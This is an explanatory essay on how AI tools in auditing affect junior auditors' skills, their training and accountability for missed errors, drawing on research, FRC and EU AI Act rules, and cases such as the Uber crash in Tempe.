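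Each reviewer spends 48 hours a year on manual work, 10 on tests and 8 on the day without the tool. That adds up to 66 hours, or about 4% of a working year, and 660 hours for the team. The extra time is less than this when the manual work replaces checks that the audit needs anyway. Writing 400 test cases a year would be a lot of work for one team, so it makes sense for a firm to prepare them centrally and share them.

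Whether 4% is too much or too little depends on how fast auditors lose their skills, which the evidence does not yet show. None of these studies repeatedly tested the same auditors, or the same supervisors of language-model agents, without their tools over several years. Gan and Gan propose that a firm about to introduce a new tool give it to teams in random order and test everyone without it, before the introduction and at intervals afterwards. Teams still waiting for the tool would show how much scores change for other reasons. The firm could also randomly assign some teams extra manual practice, and reduce the 12 hours if those teams did no better than the rest.

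## Training people who never did the routine work

One of the accountants who struggled at AccComp had not handled fixed assets before the software arrived, so retraining could not restore an old skill. An associate who joins an audit firm today may be in the same position. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe novices who never become good at the work, as distinct from experts whose skill decays. Never-skilling is probably harder to notice than skill decay, because the firm has no earlier test score to compare with the associate's current one.

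### What vouching and reconciling taught

Associates traditionally spent much of their first years vouching and reconciling. Vouching means tracing an entry in the accounts to its supporting documents, such as an invoice and a delivery note. Reconciling means explaining every difference between two records of the same balance, such as the ledger and the bank statement.

Suppose an associate reconciles the retailer's bank account for several months of the year. She learns that card payments reach the bank two days after a sale, less a fee, and that weekend takings arrive together on Tuesday. She also vouches 200 sales and learns that home deliveries always have a carrier's reference and shop collections never do. Later, the client's staff tell her that £30,000 is missing because the card company took three weeks to pay. She knows it normally pays within two days, so she asks for more evidence.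 An associate who has never reconciled the account may find the explanation reasonable.

*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes expertise as a store of patterns. People can acquire these patterns by doing the work, but this is less likely the more complex the work is. Novices also tend to remember the surface details of a case. After finding a false invoice, an associate might remember that it came from a cleaning company and forget that the supplier shared a bank account with an employee. Routine work was therefore probably a slow way to learn, and associates may have learned much less from the 500th invoice than from the 50th. None of the research below measured how much of an auditor's judgement comes from vouching.

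### Technology dominance

In the 1980s, large accounting firms promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but about a decade later they had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when such systems would help.

The theory starts with reliance, which means letting a decision aid shape one's own decision. Inexperienced people rely on an aid readily. Experienced people rely on one more when the task is complex, when they are familiar with the aid, and when it seems to reason as an expert would.

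The effect of a decision aid depends on whether the user's expertise matches the aid's. Arnold and Sutton expected an expert to benefit by treating the aid as an "electronic colleague", but thought the same aid would make a novice more likely to decide badly. The novice has to interpret the evidence before entering it and then judge whether the answer is reasonable. Suppose an associate misreads a contract and enters that the customer cannot return goods. The tool then calculates the wrong revenue. An expert might notice that the figure is too high for that kind of contract, but the associate has nothing to compare it with.

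Arnold and Sutton also predicted that, over the years, experts would lose skill, novices would fail to gain it, and the profession's knowledge would grow more slowly. That slowdown could happen if auditors stop debating how to improve methods already built into a system.

The 2022 revision keeps the original propositions almost unchanged and adds explanations for them. Sutton and colleagues propose that novices put their effort into completing the system's steps rather than into the decision, and that quick answers make them overestimate their knowledge. A system that prescribes every step makes both problems worse. A system that shows novices how the parts of a case fit together should help them learn. Some of this reasoning comes from research on internet search engines, and Sutton and colleagues assume that professional software has similar effects.

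Two of the three writers devised the original theory, so their reading of the evidence may be favourable, but they cite several relevant studies. In an experiment by Seow, novices assessed a company's controls. Those whose software gave more guidance missed more of the weaknesses that the software did not list. McCall and colleagues taught one group of management accountants with a computerised knowledge system and another with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the course, but remembered less and performed worse several weeks later, when they had no materials to consult.

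Dowling and colleagues came closest to measuring the long-term effect on auditors. They asked audit seniors from several firms to identify risks by hand. Seniors whose firms used highly restrictive software did significantly worse than those whose firms used a less restrictive kind. This fits the theory, but the seniors were not randomly assigned to their firms, and the firms may also have differed in recruitment, training or clients.

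Evidence from interviews with auditors is less consistent. Dowling and Leech found that junior auditors at a major firm believed their software made them better than their predecessors, while experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could work without it. Junior auditors interviewed by Stensjö readily admitted that they did not know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Sutton and colleagues cite both studies in support of their argument, but only the juniors in Dowling and Leech's study were overconfident.

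The prediction that knowledge will stagnate across the whole profession has hardly been tested. Sutton and colleagues ask how anyone would know that a field's knowledge had stagnated, and they accept that designing these systems could also produce new knowledge.

### Learning with an AI assistant

The older audit systems prescribed the steps, but a language model answers whatever the user asks, so how much the user learns may depend more on their questions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

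The group with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores follow a normal curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

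The group with the assistant was not significantly faster. It fell furthest behind on quiz questions about finding faults in code, which were the most like exception handling. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think these people learned by fixing the errors themselves.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
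|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

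The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%. Anthropic, the AI developer where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports an average of 67% for the group without AI, so these 12 seem to have lost nothing by using the assistant. But they chose how to work, and people who ask about concepts may learn more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered later.

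Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. They were new to only one library, so they had more knowledge to fall back on than an audit associate who is new to the whole job. The results probably point in the same direction for her, though the size of the effect may differ. She is likely to learn more by asking an assistant why a right of return affects revenue than by asking it to write her conclusion about a contract.

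Two other trials also suggest that AI may help associates more by criticising their work than by doing it for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without help. In the other trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

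### Practice on real and simulated cases

Trainees can also lose practice when technology allows an expert to work without them. Matt Beane studied this in surgery. In a traditional operation, a senior trainee often leads with guidance from an experienced surgeon. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can do the whole operation alone, and he knows that the trainee would be slower and make more mistakes. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a trainee who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes in a four-hour procedure. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

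For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane observed surgical teams at five sites over two years and interviewed staff at 13 teaching hospitals. Only a minority of trainees became competent with a surgical robot. These trainees specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, often against hospital norms.

Beane also reports a case from investment banking that is closer to audit. Junior analysts at one firm collected software reports on companies and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted the results. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company from start to finish. The group also discovered that different software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company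 that differed by billions of dollars. An audit associate who only exports flagged items for a manager to judge misses the same kind of practice.

Beane recommends letting learners struggle with real work rather than simulations. Medical research gives some reason to disagree. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) compared traditional clinical training with simulation that included deliberate practice (repeated, focused work on a skill with feedback). Of 3,742 articles, 14 met the review's criteria, and together they showed an overall effect size of 0.71 in favour of simulation. *A critical review of simulation-based medical education research* (2010) puts feedback and deliberate practice first among 12 features of good simulation training.

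The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a simulation can teach one procedure well without preparing someone for a whole operation. Gan and Gan note that simulation had an advantage for specific skills, and that a firm has to check, task by task, whether exercises reproduce the range of cases in routine work. Old audit files make cheap simulations, and mistakes on them harm nobody. But associates also need live cases, because old files cannot teach them how to press a finance manager who is avoiding a question.

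### Whether firms still hire juniors

A training plan is of little use if firms stop recruiting associates. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026), a commentary, describes graduate hiring in professional services as "switched off at the bottom". It also reports that KPMG is cutting about 10% of its US audit partners. These cuts show that the firm is changing its structure, but not how many graduates it recruits.

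Research on earlier AI tools found an increase in junior audit jobs. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, Law and Shen (2024) used more than 407,000 CVs from 648 US audit offices, covering 2011 to 2019. They took the hiring of an AI specialist as a sign that an office had begun to use AI. Offices that hired one later had 4.3% more auditors, relative to offices that had not, and the increase was mainly among junior and mid-level staff. None of the 11 audit partners they interviewed said that AI had replaced auditors or would do so.

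Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process*. Using more than 310,000 CVs from the 36 largest firms, they found that investment in AI eventually displaces auditors, though the effect takes several years to appear. Law and Shen reply that this result concerns the growth rate of auditor jobs, which can fall while the number of jobs still rises. They also found that the result depends on controlling for both firm size and membership of the four largest firms, two measures so closely related that using them together may exaggerate the statistical significance.

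Law and Shen's measure has a weakness too. Partners in their study said that firms usually pay for AI nationally and let local offices decide whether to use it, so an office with no AI specialists may use the same tools as an office with several. Growing offices may also hire more people of every kind, although Law and Shen got similar results when they used the local supply of AI talent to account for this.

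Both datasets cover a period before language models could draft audit work, so neither establishes what firms are doing now. They also measure the number of jobs, not what people learn in them. An office could employ 4% more associates without giving them any routine work, such as vouching invoices.

### The case for optimism

Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that accountancy loses low-level tasks with every change in technology and has to reinvent the parts of the job that add value. He thinks AI cannot replace auditors' professional scepticism, challenge to management or fine judgements.

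Some evidence supports this. Law and Shen found that audit offices with AI specialists asked for more cognitive and customer-service skills in their job advertisements and gave more accurate opinions on clients' controls and ability to stay in business. Associates who no longer match thousands of identical card sales could also spend the time on a wider variety of cases. They may lose less than their managers fear if they learned little from repeating the same task for the 500th time.

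But Moriarty's argument is about the skills auditors will need, and newcomers still have to acquire them. Moriarty says that firms and professional bodies need to develop "a compelling vision for the next generation".

The FRC's 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI says little about how to train reviewers who never did the routine work. It lists the gradual erosion of human knowledge and expertise as an organisational risk, but covers only risks to audit quality on engagements where a firm uses the technology. That limit is reasonable for guidance aimed at the technical teams who develop AI tools, but a firm could follow the guidance on every audit and still have no plan for training its future reviewers.

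### A two-year training plan

The plan below is for an associate who joins in September and should be able to handle ordinary exceptions alone two years later. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so the quantities are a starting point.

| Months | Work | Feedback | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Vouch 300 ordinary entries and complete 20 reconciliations by hand | A senior discusses one entry in ten with her | She can explain how sales at three clients normally reach the ledger |
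| 7–12 | Investigate 120 past exceptions with known outcomes, half of them errors | She sees the answer after each case and meets a senior for half an hour a week | She can explain the cause of each error she missed |
| 13–21 | Investigate 150 live flagged items under supervision | A second reviewer checks every item within two days | The reviewer has found no serious mistake in her last 30 items |
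| 22–24 | Take a test of 40 new cases without the tool, then start handling exceptions alone | A reviewer rechecks a random sample of the items she clears | She passes the test |

The manual work takes about 115 hours, at 15 minutes an entry and two hours a reconciliation. Much of it can be testing that the audit needs anyway, as with the practice for experienced reviewers. Before opening the documents for an entry, the associate writes down what she expects to find. She may ask an AI assistant why a rule exists or what a document is for, but not whether the entry is correct. Working on three clients helps her tell one company's habits from normal practice.

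In the second stage, the pump manufacturer's £640,000 entry would make a good case. The associate receives the ledger entry, the contract and the finance manager's explanation, and can ask for other documents. If she clears the entry because Harlow Water paid, the senior explains why payment does not determine which year the entry belongs in. Her next case should test the same point with different details, such as a software licence that a customer paid for in advance, because she may otherwise learn to question only pump sales.

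Errors that earlier reviewers caught are probably easier to spot than those they missed, so the firm should include some cases whose errors were found only later. Someone should also recheck the supposed false alarms, because an earlier reviewer may have cleared a real error. At half an hour each, the 120 cases take 60 hours.

The live items get the trainee used to a queue in which most flags are harmless. She investigates each item before seeing the tool's assessment and questions the client's staff herself. The supervisor will often be tempted to take over, as the surgeons did with the robot, because he could finish sooner. He should step in only to prevent a serious mistake, and otherwise wait until she has written a conclusion.

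The final test contains 20 errors and 20 correct entries. To pass, she must find at least 15 of the errors and pursue no more than four of the correct entries. She takes it without the tool because, as the mathematics students showed, people who do well with help can still do poorly on their own.

The pass mark allows for some bad luck, but chance still affects who passes. If cases are independent and equally difficult, an associate who normally finds 85% of errors and pursues 10% of correct entries has an 89% chance of passing. One who finds 60% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate, has a 12% chance. If this second associate could retake the test immediately with new cases, her chance of passing at least once would rise to 23%. Anyone who fails should therefore do another month of supervised items before trying again.

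The manual work, past cases and test take the associate about 185 hours, or just under 6% of two working years. Seniors and reviewers spend about 58 hours on her before the test, mostly checking her 150 live items. A firm that has cut junior staff to save money may find those 58 hours hardest to provide, since its remaining seniors will have more flagged items of their own.

An associate who passes starts with exceptions below a value set by the firm, and with types of transaction she has already investigated under supervision. She still takes any sign of fraud to her manager and the engagement partner.

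## Deciding who answers for a badly handled exception

An associate who handles exceptions alone initials each item she closes. Suppose her manager allows her 150 hours to clear the 1,140 flagged items in the million-entry ledger, which is just under eight minutes an item. She spends six minutes on a £90,000 sale, accepts the explanation from the client's staff and closes it. A year later, the customer turns out never to have existed.

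Anyone who opens the file will see the associate's initials beside the sale, so she is likely to get the blame. Liability lies mainly with the firm and the engagement partner, who gave the opinion. The client may sue the firm, and the regulator may fine both the firm and the partner. The manager was probably best placed to prevent the error. Writing to the customer might have exposed the problem with the sale, but an associate with eight minutes per item will rarely do that.

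### The partner's duty and the firm's

Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021), the engagement partner is "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for managing the audit's quality. The partner may assign tasks to skilled team members but must direct and supervise them and review their work.

Some duties stay with the partner personally. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to assess whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. A partner who sees only a count of closed items in the last week would struggle to do this. The partner must also determine that the team has enough resources, competence and time, and must act if it does not, for example by asking the firm for more staff. The partner is therefore also responsible for the 150-hour budget, even if the manager set it.

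A separate standard, ISQM (UK) 1, covers the firm. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), it requires a firm to set quality objectives, respond to the risks, correct deficiencies and evaluate each year whether its system is working. The FRC's *Proposed ISA UK 600 Revised Conforming and Consequential amendments* would explicitly make the partner responsible for complying with the auditing standards and issuing an appropriate report, and the firm responsible for a quality system that supports the partner. If a firm gives its partners a tool that omits a warehouse without warning, both the firm and the partner may have failed to meet their responsibilities.

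A firm with a sound system can still carry out a poor audit. In its 2026 review, the FRC found that most of the largest firms were improving their systems, but individual inspection results still varied. Problems persisted in areas that need judgement and robust challenge, including revenue.

### What regulators have said about AI

In its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, the FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three classes. Each can lead to a badly handled exception:

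| Class of risk | How the false sale could slip through |
|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool rates the sale as low concern |
| Misuse of output | The firm means the rating to inform the reviewer's judgement, but she treats it as the conclusion |
| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's own manual allows reviewers to close items on the rating alone |

The FRC describes four kinds of mitigation for deficient output: system design and development, certification before release, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. A firm can justify doing less of one if it does more of another. For example, if a tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm may reasonably ask for a lighter review.

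The FRC treats the reviewer as a source of risk as well as a safeguard. If an auditor makes a poor decision at a control point, perhaps through automation bias or a lack of technical knowledge, the FRC counts that decision as a faulty input to the system. A firm investigating the false sale could therefore record it as the associate's mistake, although the cause might equally be poor training or too little time.

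The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), published with the guidance, says that accountability remains with firms and Responsible Individuals, the people a firm authorises to sign audit reports. Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, told City AM that the regulator's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, rather than the algorithms. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise concludes that firms and partners remain fully responsible however autonomous a tool becomes.

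India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), took the same position in August 2026. In a note reported by the Financial Express, it called the auditor's responsibility "non-delegable" and warned that technology "cannot be invoked to explain away an inappropriate conclusion". Firms must evaluate a tool themselves instead of relying on the vendor's accuracy claims. But the NFRA accepts that the checks should match the risk, so a translation tool needs less scrutiny than an agent that selects and tests audit samples.

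The responsibility of the companies that build the tools is less settled. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*, another law firm's commentary, reports that audit firms need more clarity about where developers' responsibilities end and users' begin. A contract may let an audit firm recover money from a supplier, but the partner still has to answer to the regulator.

### When auditors share what the tool finds

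Responsibility can also become blurred between the auditor and the client. On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on auditors who share insights from AI and other technology with the companies they audit, or who give those companies access to the technology. It adds no new requirements. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats to independence:

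- **Management:** the auditor effectively helps to run the company.
- **Self-review:** the auditor later has to assess its own work.
- **Self-interest:** the auditor may seem to be demonstrating its technology to win more business.
- **Familiarity:** the auditor becomes, or appears to become, too close to management.

The pump manufacturer's billing system, for example, records sales too early. If this is a significant control deficiency, the standards require the auditors to report it to those who oversee the company, and Wraight notes that this required reporting does not threaten independence. Umesh (2026) writes in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit.

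The auditors might then offer the company their tool so that its staff could check for wrongly dated sales every month. If the company came to rely on the tool as one of its controls, the auditors would be assessing their own tool's results the following year. The finance team and the auditors might also each assume that the other had dealt with anything the tool missed.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

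The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns the design of such a system. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops it or has it developed, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
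- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An accounting firm that builds a tool for its own staff would be both provider and deployer. For a breach, the organisation, rather than the person overseeing the system, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

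Most audit tools are unlikely to count as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, policing and border control, but not auditing accounts. A tool that flags journal entries for an auditor to examine is therefore not high-risk.

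Software that monitors the auditors themselves could fall under Annex III, which covers systems intended to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. If a firm used an AI system to score associates on how many planted errors they caught, and used those scores in their appraisals, Articles 14 and 26 would probably apply to that system, even though they do not apply to the audit tool.

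These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act can also apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

Audit firms could still use Article 26 as a model, because it requires the organisation to equip its overseers as well as appoint them. It does not mention time, though ISA 220 does. Article 14's requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weaker, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

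### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, when a control panel light suggested that a valve had closed although it was stuck open.

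In a more recent example, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone during the trip. It also found that the company had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency.

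The investigation's findings show that much of what went wrong was outside Vasquez's control. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators at work, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

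In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She was the only person who faced criminal charges, though Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since someone watching the road might have avoided the crash. Elish's argument applies even when an operator is partly at fault, as long as she gets more of the blame than her control over the outcome justifies.

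In auditing, unlike in the Tempe case, formal responsibility starts with senior people. After KPMG staff misled FRC inspectors about the audits of the construction company Carillion and another company, a tribunal in 2022 fined the firm £14.4 million. It fined the Carillion partner £250,000 and excluded him from his professional body for ten years, while the most junior person involved received a severe reprimand and no fine. The case concerned false documents rather than a missed exception, but it shows that regulators can penalise senior people.

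Inside the firm, an associate may still be blamed, and get a poor appraisal or lose her job. The partner may fit Elish's description too, because he signs for the results of a tool that he did not choose and cannot fully inspect. Most of the largest firms certify their common tools centrally or globally, and the FRC notes that a firm usually cannot obtain the data a supplier used to train its language model.

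### Whether a named overseer makes the system safer

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public decisions. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect, such as reliably telling good algorithmic advice from bad. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because a government agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and can blame that person when they do not.

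Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and accept or reject it.

One reply is that a named person with real powers still has a reason to check. A partner who could lose the right to sign audits has more at stake than an official approving a queue of algorithmic recommendations. Removing the partner's name would remove someone who can refuse to sign, without improving the tool. The first step of Green's argument is also too strong if it means that people always fail. In the simulated process plant, 19 of Bahner and colleagues' 24 participants did not follow the wrong diagnosis.

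But a partner who is very anxious to catch false sales may still never see the ones the tool didn't flag. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to information about it, self-control and the right intentions. Having to sign may strengthen a partner's intentions, but the firm has to give partners the power and the information.

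Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right for audit firms even if his pessimism goes too far. A firm can test reviewers and a tool together on old cases before it relies on them. The FRC comes close to this when it suggests a firm may restrict how and when staff use a tool if review may not reliably catch its errors.

### What people should have to justify

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong or silent. Participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those accountable for something else, such as response speed, or for nothing in particular.

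A manager who tracks how many items each associate closes per hour makes associates accountable for speed. The experiment gives no reason to think this would make them check the tool more carefully, and they might well check it less.

Accountability imposed from outside may do little to reduce professionals' errors. In their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes. Auditors may resemble the pilots, because their names are already on the audit file.

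The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person whose opinion they don't know. When they know what that person wants, they tend to move towards it. If a manager tells the team that he wants the exception queue empty by Friday, his associates may find plausible explanations for every exception so that they can clear it.

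Supervisors may also judge an investigation by what it finds, as they did in the 2016 study by Brazel and colleagues. Because most flagged items are harmless, an associate judged this way would usually be rated lower for investigating.

A written explanation does not seem to solve the problem. In a follow-up study, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019), Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues included a note in the audit budget file that the extra hours spent on an investigation were due to scepticism. Evaluators still penalised the auditors who found nothing. Consistent rewards may help, and a supervisor could also rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result. The pump entry, for instance, deserved a letter to Harlow Water whether or not the delivery date turned out to be wrong.

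### What the largest firms did not measure

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. None had formal monitoring to quantify how the tools affected audit quality. Where firms did monitor tools, they mainly tracked how many teams used them, typically for licensing. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template, although others said they communicated them through training and guidance. Firms generally relied on the person in charge of each tool to notice changes that required a new certification.

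The finding covers all automated tools, including ordinary data analytics, not just AI. It is based on information the firms supplied in 2024, and they told the FRC they were working on better monitoring. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that the FRC planned to review generative AI at the eight largest firms later in 2026, which may provide more recent evidence.

Without such measurements, a firm that investigates a missed error can see who cleared the item but not whether the tool often misleads reviewers. Suppose the tool gives ten associates the same kind of wrong rating. If nine accept it, the firm should look at the tool and the training, but if only one does, it should look at her work. Somebody has to collect wrong ratings from different audits and record how each reviewer responded before the firm can make that comparison.

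Responsibility is also harder to assign once a tool is in use. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial companies, found that some companies had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When problems arose, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge decisions, and rules added later left gaps in accountability.

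### A responsibility table

An audit team can agree on a table like this one before it first runs a tool. Each row should contain one person's name. In a small team, the same person may appear in two rows.

| Role | Answers for | Authority | Time | Information | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool builder | Whether the tool works as described | To delay a release | To test it before the busy season | Errors that audit teams find later | Software, and enough auditing to recognise a misstatement |
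| Threshold setter | Which cases nobody will examine | To set the threshold by the evidence needed, not by the staff available | To try several settings on past data | Error rates above and below the threshold | The client's business and basic statistics |
| Reviewer | The evidence for each item she closes | To contact outsiders and to refuse to close an item | 15 minutes an item on average, with more for difficult ones | Original documents and the tool's known weaknesses | A pass in the test without the tool |
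| Manager | The workload and the quality of the reviewers' decisions | To move staff or ask for a later deadline | To recheck a sample of cleared items | Results of planted errors and rechecks | The ability to do the reviewer's work by hand |
| Partner | The opinion, and the decision to rely on the tool | To delay the opinion or refuse to sign it | To take part throughout the audit | What the tool does not cover, and every dispute about a large item | Judgement about the whole company |

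When one of the conditions is missing, the person in that row should tell whoever can supply it. The associate with eight minutes per item would write to tell her manager that she can't get outside evidence for the large sales in that time. If the manager couldn't find more hours, he would tell the partner, who has a duty under ISA 220 to act. From then on, the person who knew about the shortage and could have corrected it is responsible within the firm for its consequences.

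This arrangement determines how the firm appraises its staff and where it looks for the cause of an error. The partner remains responsible, and a regulator would have no reason to accept the arrangement as a defence.

It is easy to underestimate how much time a manager needs to check a reviewer's work. A reviewer who catches 90% of the 140 errors in the queue and clears 900 of the harmless items has cleared 914 items, 14 of them wrongly. If the manager rechecks 30 of these at random, he has a little over a one-in-three chance of including any of the 14. For a 95% chance, he would need to recheck about 175, which takes 44 hours. He could start with the largest items and those where the client's explanation was the main evidence, since an error there would matter most.

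### The record for each closed item

When The Irish Times reported on KPMG's experimental audit, Mark Babington of the FRC listed what auditors must be able to do with any technology. They need to explain how they used it, challenge its output and "stand behind the evidence", he told the newspaper. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, expects the FRC to ask for five records in an investigation:

- why the firm chose the tool
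- how it tested the tool before use
- how far the team used it
- how the team reviewed the output
- why the team considered the results reliable enough.

The firm can keep much of the material on choosing and testing a tool centrally. The audit file needs the rest, including what happened to individual items. For the pump entry, the record might look like this:

| What to record | The pump entry |
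|---|---|
| The item, and the tool's version and settings | Revenue of £640,000 on 30 December; the version and threshold in use that day |
| Why the tool flagged it | A manual entry just before the year end by someone who rarely posts to revenue |
| What the reviewer expected, and when she wrote it | 16 pumps at £40,000 each, signed for by 31 December; written before she read the tool's assessment |
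| The evidence and who supplied it | Delivery dates direct from the carrier and from Harlow Water |
| Anything that pointed the other way | The tool's "low concern" rating and the payment on 28 January |
| The result | Misstatement and control deviation; question of fraud referred to the partner |
| Other entries with the same cause | Two deliveries, worth £410,000 together |
| Who closed the item and who reviewed it | The associate's and manager's names, with dates |
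| Anything the reviewer asked for and did not get | Nothing |

An automatic log cannot replace this record. Burnet said that KPMG's system logged and timestamped its agents' interactions with documents, down to individual characters. Such a log can show that an agent opened the contract, but not why a person accepted the agent's conclusion.

Records also take time. At three minutes each, 1,140 of them would take 57 hours, a fifth of the 285-hour budget. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) warns that too much documentation can take time from work that would improve the audit more. It also accepts that a team that has checked all of a tool's output against the cited sources may need to write less about the tool. If 700 of the items share one harmless cause, a single record can cover the group, listing the items and the sample that the team tested. Separate records for the other 440 would take 22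 hours.

The last line of the record will usually be empty, but it protects the associate. If she asked for another hour to write to the customer and the manager refused, the file shows who made the decision. Some associates will hesitate to record a refusal by the person who appraises them. ISA 220 makes the partner responsible for supporting team members so that they can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The partner could begin by reading that line on the largest items before signing.
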